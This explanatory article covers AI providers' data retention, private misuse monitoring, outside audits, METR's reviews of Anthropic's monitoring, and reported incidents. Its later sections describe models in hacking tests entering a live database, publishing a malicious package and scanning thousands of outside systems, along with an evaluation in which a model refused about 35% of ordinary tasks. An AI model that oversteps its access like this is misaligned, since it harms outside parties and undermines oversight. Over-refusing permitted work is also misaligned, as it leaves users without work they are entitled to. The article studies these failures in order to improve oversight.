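Under every OpenAI arrangement, even ZDR, OpenAI scans the images and files that customers upload. If its classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image and a person reviews it. ZDR has this exception because US law requires providers to report such material once they know about it. A false positive can therefore lead a stranger to view an innocent image, though few of the bank's engineers are likely to upload images.

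OpenAI can also impose Safety Retention on a customer if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then store content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content. It does not store the customer's other data. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand, so honest customers don't find out later that someone was reading their sessions. But the notice also gives a suspected customer time to stop or move elsewhere.

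People with personal accounts get none of these protections. ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, as The Next Web points out, and Private Safety Processing doesn't cover them either. When a Claude user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from back-end storage within 30 days. If the user has allowed Anthropic to train on their chats, it may keep the data in de-identified form for up to five years. Elena, who told Claude about her cancer while writing to her bank, therefore has weaker protection than the bank. If an engineer pastes a table of customers into a personal account, the bank's agreement with the provider no longer protects that table.

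### Hidden from staff, readable by software

The promise that OpenAI's personnel can't read a customer's content applies only to people, and Convective points out that automated systems still process the content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests asking providers whether they will train on private data or show it to humans. A provider could truthfully answer no to both questions even if its software read all of the data.

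Some exposure of customer data is unavoidable under any of these arrangements. A model has to read a prompt to answer it, so the text passes through the provider's machines in readable form. Monitoring across sessions adds to this exposure because the software can process the text again for weeks afterwards.

Keeping staff out still protects the bank from casual snooping, but employees also write the software and decide what it reports. If OpenAI changed its monitor to return a summary instead of a category, its staff would learn much more. Remote attestation could let the bank check which program decrypts its records. Without it, the bank now has to take the company's word about its code instead of its staff. Tetali lists trust boundaries as an unsolved problem in such systems.

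Some information reaches the provider in any case. Forlini reports that data security experts think AI companies could learn how their customers operate without training on those customers' data. An index and a stream of alerts would reveal much less about this than the prompts themselves, but they could show, for example, that a bank had received 40 alerts about data theft in a month. The bank might not want its supplier, or anyone who hacked its supplier, to know that.

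Where the data is stored probably matters more than who has permission to read it. A provider under court order can't hand over copies of conversations it doesn't have, so whoever wants them has to get them from the bank that stores them. Under Private Retention, however, OpenAI stores the logs and promises to keep people from accessing them except where the law requires it.

### The customer as investigator

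Gogia argues that zero data retention shifts the work of investigating misuse to the customer rather than removing it. Anthropic replies that many customers asked for this. Some handle privileged legal material or unpublished financial information that only people with the right clearance may see, and their own reviewers already have that clearance. Customers also have context the provider lacks. A bank, for example, knows whether it hired an engineer to test its defences. In Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo describes the division of labour: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

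That suits a bank with a large security department, but smaller customers may struggle, because even a firm of 30 people would need someone who knew how to judge a flag. A monitor that looks only for serious misuse should raise few flags, but neither company's announcement gives an error rate. Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, though the customer pays its cloud company for the storage and for each time the software reads from it.

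The records may also be too incomplete for an investigation. Gogia says that Private Safety Processing isn't a forensic record and that OpenAI doesn't claim it is. If the sampling policy skipped the thief's first request, that request would not be in the store, so the bank would still need its own complete log.

A bigger problem is that the customer may be investigating itself. If an outsider has stolen a login, or an engineer is stealing data, the bank and the provider both want to stop it. But if managers told the engineer to do it, or the customer is a front company for criminals, the flag goes to the people responsible. OpenAI would at least see a category and a severity, and it could close the account if the alerts continued.

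Both companies reduce this risk by choosing which customers to admit. OpenAI must approve customers for ZDR, and Anthropic limits its interim arrangement to eligible organisations. This should keep out most front companies, but it does nothing about misconduct inside a respectable firm. It also makes access to the private version depend partly on the provider's opinion of the customer.

An intruder with administrator rights in the bank's cloud account might also be able to delete the stored records or change their expiry rules. OpenAI's software could detect the loss, because its index would point to records that no longer existed, but it couldn't recover the contents. The bank can make this tampering harder by keeping the records in a separate account, run by administrators who don't manage the coding agent.

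Splitting the data among customers may also hide attacks that involve several of them. If the same group steals logins at five banks, a provider that holds everyone's data can compare the sessions. If each bank holds its own records under its own key, the provider's software needs permission from all five to compare them. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to detect coordination across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers. Alerts alone might show that five banks had the same problem in the same week, but they would miss any bank whose sessions never triggered one.

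### Checking the monitor from outside

The announcements list the kinds of misuse that the monitors look for, but not the rules or thresholds for a flag, the sampling rate or the error rates. Without the sampling rate, for example, the bank can't tell whether it has a 1.7% or a 61% chance of storing enough of the thief's requests to see a pattern. OpenAI directs customers to a technical white paper and an implementation guide for more detail on Private Safety Processing. The companies could share the thresholds with auditors and customers' security teams under a confidentiality agreement without making them public.

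Gogia thinks the design is feasible and verification is the hard part. Customers can do some of the verification themselves because they receive the alerts. The bank could have its staff act out the theft on test systems, using several accounts over several weeks, and see whether an alert arrives. It should arrange this with the provider first, or the provider might suspend its account. Like any test with planted misuse, this covers only the attacks the bank thought of. It also can't show what else the software does with the data.

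Checking how monitoring handles customer data requires access inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. A bank should ask whether this work includes Private Safety Processing and whether the bank can read the results. All four organisations specialise in the behaviour of AI models, so a security auditor is also needed to check who can use a key, what the index contains and whether deletion works.

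Anthropic says that it records every instance of human access in a "tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify". That protects against a dishonest reviewer, but Anthropic runs the log, so customers need independent evidence to detect changes by the company itself. Eligible organisations can get access logs for their own data, and a customer who received each entry as it was written could compare those copies with the log later. To check for unrecorded access, an auditor could have an approved reviewer open a test conversation at an agreed time and see whether the customer receives the entry.

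## What outside reviews and incidents have shown

An outside auditor has to see things a company would rather keep private, and the auditor often has secrets too. Suppose a bank hires an auditor to test an AI company's monitor with 500 invented examples of theft. The AI company won't hand over the monitor, and the auditor won't share the examples in case the company trains the monitor on them.

Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let Pₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and Rₑ the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap:

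Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅

It becomes mutual if the evaluator also wants to hide something the owner needs (Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅). At the bank, the AI company might need to see the thefts its monitor missed, to check that they really were thefts.

Besides being able to send questions, evaluators need to know that they are testing the version customers use, because a company could pass the test with one version and sell another. An identification number that reveals nothing else about the model would be enough to confirm this. Evaluators would also like to see the probability behind each answer. If a monitor blocks a certain session 70% of the time, they could learn that from a single run with the probability, instead of running the session many times and counting the verdicts. But outsiders can use such probabilities to work out how a model is built, which gives its owner a reason to hide them.

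The evaluators' fear of leaks is reasonable. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models were trained on leaked test questions. Such leaks are often accidental, so even an honest company's promise doesn't rule them out.

### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes PySyft, free software that lets a researcher ask questions about data without seeing it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials of it.

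One outside review came out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, internet companies and civil society groups that formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. In 2023, the French video site Dailymotion loaded a secure server with data on how strongly its algorithm had recommended each video. To test whether the algorithm favoured suggestive videos, outside researchers wrote code using mock data and sent it to Dailymotion with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. Without ever seeing the underlying records, the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

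Beers and Toner say this arrangement made extensive legal review unnecessary, though they don't say how long Dailymotion took to approve the request. A case study on the British government's website, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, reports that four researchers received differentially private results from Dailymotion and LinkedIn, and that each company set its own privacy budget (the total ε).

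The trial protected privacy, but the researchers depended heavily on the companies. A company that sets the budget can choose one so small that the noise hides an embarrassing result. It also decides which records to load, and the researchers can't tell if some are missing. Beers and Toner acknowledge that the companies could refuse any question, and suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research they would rather decline.

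The other trial, in 2024, involved Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. Both went into a trusted execution environment, which ran only code that both sides had approved. Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model, but not the questions. The institute could see the model's architecture but could not copy its weights.

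In the test that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, approval took longer than computing. The two sides needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test, with everybody on the same call. Computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The total excludes setting up the servers beforehand.

The trial involved no real secrets, however. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and the test used five rows of a public dataset. With real secrets, each side's lawyers and security staff would have read the code much more carefully, so 28 minutes is a poor guide to how long a real audit would take. OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not achieve its main goal of having two organisations protect confidential assets.

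### A test with real secrets

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial in August that did involve real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, brought prompts about subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, taken from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers to these prompts, and its staff judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

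Each side has to know what the code in such an environment will do with its secrets before sending them there, but the code may be secret too. PySyft lets a company hide parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list could include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection.

Google could not meet this standard for Gemini. According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, replacing all of its proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all the code. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation report. The usual guarantee is that nobody can read the data unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Here the cloud company also owned the model, so AVERI had to trust the company it was testing.

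The announcement's statement that Google "cannot see" the prompts is therefore too strong, since Google might have been able to see them with a determined effort. But the arrangement does protect against the most likely kind of leak, in which a logging system stores the prompts and they later end up in training data. The paper contains no test scores, so it shows that the procedure can work but not what the evaluators learned about Gemini. Trask and colleagues found, as in 2024, that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

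None of these trials tested an oversight tool, but a monitor should be easier to test than a chatbot. Many monitors are small models, and their output can be a single word. The bank's auditor could load the 500 invented thefts, learn how many the monitor missed, and keep the thefts secret for next year's test. Measuring false positives would be harder because it takes real, harmless sessions. The bank would have to approve their use, and somebody would have to check that they were harmless.

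### ARC Prize and Claude Fable 5

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that tests abstract reasoning. It publishes some puzzles and keeps others private. To test a company's model, it has to send private puzzles to that company's servers, so it requires a zero data retention agreement from every provider. It holds back other private puzzles even from these tests, and Bucknall and colleagues note that this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" set.

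When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it retained data for 30 days to catch misuse. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under that rule, so the public lost an independent measurement of one of the most capable models available. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

Retention seems to have been the obstacle, because ARC Prize kept testing other Anthropic models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports verified scores, including 90.4% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, for a model released in July that isn't on Anthropic's list of covered models.

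ARC Prize's decision to refuse is harder to judge. Anthropic says it doesn't train on business customers' data without permission. ARC Prize can't check that promise, but it can't check a zero data retention agreement either. Still, an evaluator can't make a leaked puzzle secret again, so even a small extra risk may not be worth taking. Anthropic could have made an exception with little risk to safety, because it would have known who was sending the puzzles, what they were for and roughly how many to expect. One refusal doesn't show how many other evaluators the rule discouraged, since an evaluator who quietly drops a test leaves no record.

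Other outside evaluators did test Fable 5, but its safety classifiers interfered. Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks, reports that the model refused about 35% of them. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over in the middle of the task. The response didn't mention the change, but a separate log entry recorded it. Without that entry, the evaluators might have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. With it, they could publish one set of results for tasks that Fable 5 had done alone and another that included Opus 4.8's work.

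### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Part of the argument concerned the monitors that watch how Claude is used inside Anthropic. An appendix on these monitors covers automated checks of past activity, tests of those checks, and classifiers that can block an action. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave the internal one to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

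Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They relied only on that internal report, so they were reviewing Anthropic's description of its monitoring. They did not run the monitors or search the transcripts themselves.

METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. But it based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

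Readers can't check that judgement without the examples. They can't tell whether the monitors missed something serious or only embarrassing, whether the problem lay in the software or in how staff handled its flags, or whether a later fix would solve it.

Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. The review's criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have blocked it. A favourable review under the same terms would be weaker evidence, since readers would not know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one.

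Anthropic could make such a review easier to check without publishing the examples now. It could state how many there were and how the monitor responded to each, and publish a salted hash of the file that METR read. If it released the examples in a few years, readers could confirm that they were the ones METR had seen. A second outside reviewer could also read the file and report whether they agreed with METR.

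*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, says the August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but it took too long to notice it. A company can look for such gaps by regularly sending a harmless test message through every route its customers use and checking that the classifier flags it each time, as it should.

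### More access and more redactions

METR soon got much better access. From 15 October, six of its staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic also gave them computers and desks, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

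Anthropic could redact confidential details from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

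The October review had no redactions, but its writers had seen only one report. The November team saw far more, including much that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors, so there was more to remove. The lack of redactions therefore doesn't make the October review more transparent. A count of redactions is less useful to a reader than a statement like the one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

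Better access also doesn't seem to have made METR more agreeable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence in its assessment had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't see that evidence, so they have to accept METR's interpretation or reserve judgement.

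### The court order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The order arose from a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, not from a safety concern. The newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. If somebody told ChatGPT about a medical diagnosis that June and then deleted the conversation, OpenAI had to keep it, even though the user would have expected it to disappear within 30 days.

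OpenAI's duty under the order to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, and the company went back to its normal deletion schedule. However, it kept some of the data from those months, including data that people had asked it to delete, in separate storage with legal restrictions on who could see it.

The limit on retention failed here even though OpenAI had not broken its own policy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that, according to OpenAI, customers with zero data retention were unaffected because the company never had their data.

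Courts can also make a company hand over what it has kept. In a separate dispute in the same litigation, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and a higher-ranking judge upheld the order in January 2026. Those users' privacy therefore depends partly on how well OpenAI removed the details and on the court's confidentiality rules.

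This was one lawsuit, and most companies that keep logs will never face an order as broad. It also does not settle what would happen under the newer arrangements, in which a bank stores the records and OpenAI's software reads them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained whether someone who sued the AI company could obtain those logs. US courts can require a party to produce documents under its "control", even if somebody else stores them. A plaintiff might argue that OpenAI controls the records because its software has permission to decrypt them. The bank could answer that it can withdraw that permission at any time. The bank seems to have the better argument, but a court could reject it.

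### The account OpenAI banned before a shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its automated tools flagged conversations about gun violence and staff reviewed them. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed what to do and that some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI decided not to, because it judged that the case did not meet its threshold for reporting a user, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the shooting.

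Canadian ministers then demanded an explanation. OpenAI told them that it had made its criteria more flexible, so that it could report someone who had not named a target, a method or a date. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules. It also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and, because the attacker had opened a second account, better detection of banned users who return.

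According to the first account, the monitor worked, in that it flagged the conversations and people read them. But there was no outside check on the decision that followed. Nobody outside OpenAI knew that the company had considered calling the police until a newspaper reported it after the deaths. An auditor could have reviewed a sample of such cases each year, including those in which OpenAI decided to do nothing, and assessed whether the rule made sense.

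If OpenAI reported everyone it bans for violent conversations, it could give the police the names of many harmless people. If one in 5,000 of those banned went on to attack somebody, the police would receive the names of 4,999 people who would never hurt anyone for each future attacker. Some would be novelists or people describing their own fears. Officers might visit their homes, and people who need help could become afraid to talk about violent thoughts. A sensible rule depends on how many cases of each kind there are and how well reviewers can tell them apart, and a single shooting is not enough to estimate either.

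The case also doesn't prove that a report would have saved anyone. The police already knew the attacker from earlier visits about mental health, and had removed guns from the home and later returned them. A warning from OpenAI might have led them to act differently, or it might only have added to what they already knew.

The case poses a problem for the design of private monitors. Staff could weigh the decision only because they could read the conversations. They would have learned little from a label such as "violence, high". A personal account also has no organization, such as a bank, that could investigate the flag. The only other person who has the conversation is the user, who might be dangerous.

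### When tests reached real computers

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into or interfered with the systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but the models were connected to the internet. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that worked with it on the tests.

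One of Anthropic's models got into a live database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the company began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then found the incidents in its transcripts.

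Anthropic had kept the records it needed but had not been checking them for this problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls the incidents partly "a failure of operational security". A monitor using a simple rule could have raised an alarm the first time a model in a supposedly sealed test received a reply from a public internet address, without anyone having to judge what the model intended.

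The first search was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts, which an AI agent had helped to find. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that method missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August, before METR's outside review had begun, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The tests included a fourth incident, from January.

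Anthropic found that January incident more than six months after it happened. If the company had deleted its test records after 30 days, or even after the AI Act's six-month minimum, it would probably never have found the incident. Keeping the records that long was easy to justify because they came from staged tests, not customers' conversations. A bank couldn't use the same reason to keep records of every engineer's sessions for years.

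Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

It is reassuring that the search found all four incidents again, but this is a weak test because Anthropic designed the search knowing what those incidents looked like. The first stage rejected about 98% of the transcripts, so the search could have missed break-ins that didn't leave the signs that stage looked for. Random checks of the more than 470 million rejected transcripts could easily miss a few incidents too, if the sample were small enough for people to read. Anthropic also used its own model to look for misconduct by its own models, so an outside search with a different model would be useful.

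Anthropic told the three organisations soon after confirming the incidents, and two of them had not known anything was wrong. It later said it had notified all affected parties in the four incidents. Whether that includes the owners of the 9,000 scanned targets depends on who counts as affected. The transcripts record the commands a model sent and the replies it received, but not everything that happened on the other machine. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data, but confirming that would require comparing its transcripts with the victims' own logs, if they still exist.

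On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. In this case, an outside body ran the test and published the report, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic to find or disclose the incident.

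### The European Commission's inquiries

The break-ins drew the attention of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. By mid-October 2026, it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to a Euronews report summarised by The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

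A plan to investigate does not establish that either company broke the law, and the Commission may not have jurisdiction over all the tests. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests. The Commission could reply that the exemption was meant for work inside a laboratory, and that these models reached other people's computers.

The outcome matters for oversight tools because the most useful records in these cases came from internal tests. If the Act covers such tests, the Commission could ask for the transcripts and check the companies' accounts against them. If the exemption applies, the public will depend on companies to search their own records, as Anthropic did only after OpenAI had done so.
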